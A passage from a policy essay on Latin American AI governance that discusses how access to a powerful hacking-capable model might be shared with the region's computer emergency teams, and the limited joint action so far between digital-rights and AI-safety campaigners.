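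Davidson and colleagues recommend that hacking abilities go first to those who protect critical systems and then spread more widely. For some other capabilities, they suggest giving access to trusted foreign governments, but they don't explain who decides which governments are trusted. AI companies could publish their criteria and a timetable for access, and begin with Latin America's computer emergency teams, such as Brazil's CERT.br, which already handle confidential reports of security flaws.

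Such a deal would ease the conflict but leave the hierarchy in place, because Anthropic would still own the model and could withdraw it. Releasing the weights would end that dependence, but it would also give the model to every criminal group with enough computing power to run it, and nobody could undo the release. For a model as good at attack as Mythos, supervised access seems better for the region too, provided the region actually gets it. The case for restriction is much weaker for models whose worst likely use is fraud or spam.

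### Who has acted together

There has been little joint action so far. The best-known show of Northern support for the region's position is the September 2024 open letter on Brazil's digital sovereignty. It backed Brazil's right to develop its own AI, cloud services and digital infrastructure against pressure from large technology companies. More than 50 academics signed it after Brazil's Supreme Court blocked Elon Musk's platform X for defying court orders. The signatories included Cecilia Rikap, the critic of intellectual monopolies, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Thomas Piketty.

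The 2024 letter was not about catastrophic risk, and AI safety organisations did not lead it. The person it criticised most had also signed the pause letter, which probably did not help the reputation of safety campaigns in Brazil.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, comes closer to combining the two agendas. Its signatories asked governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. Their examples include mass surveillance and social scoring, which Latin American organisations also want to ban, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Juan Manuel Santos, former president of Colombia, all signed. Acemoglu seems to have signed both this appeal and the letter on Brazil. But a few shared signatories don't amount to an alliance. Stuart Russell and Paola Ricaurte both signed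 the Montevideo Declaration in 2023 without starting one.

No Latin American digital-rights organisation seems to have campaigned jointly with one of the region's catastrophic-risk groups. Access to Mythos would have been a good subject for such a campaign. Derechos Digitales could have demanded to know how Anthropic chose its partners, and some BAISH members could have helped test what the model does to an old government server.
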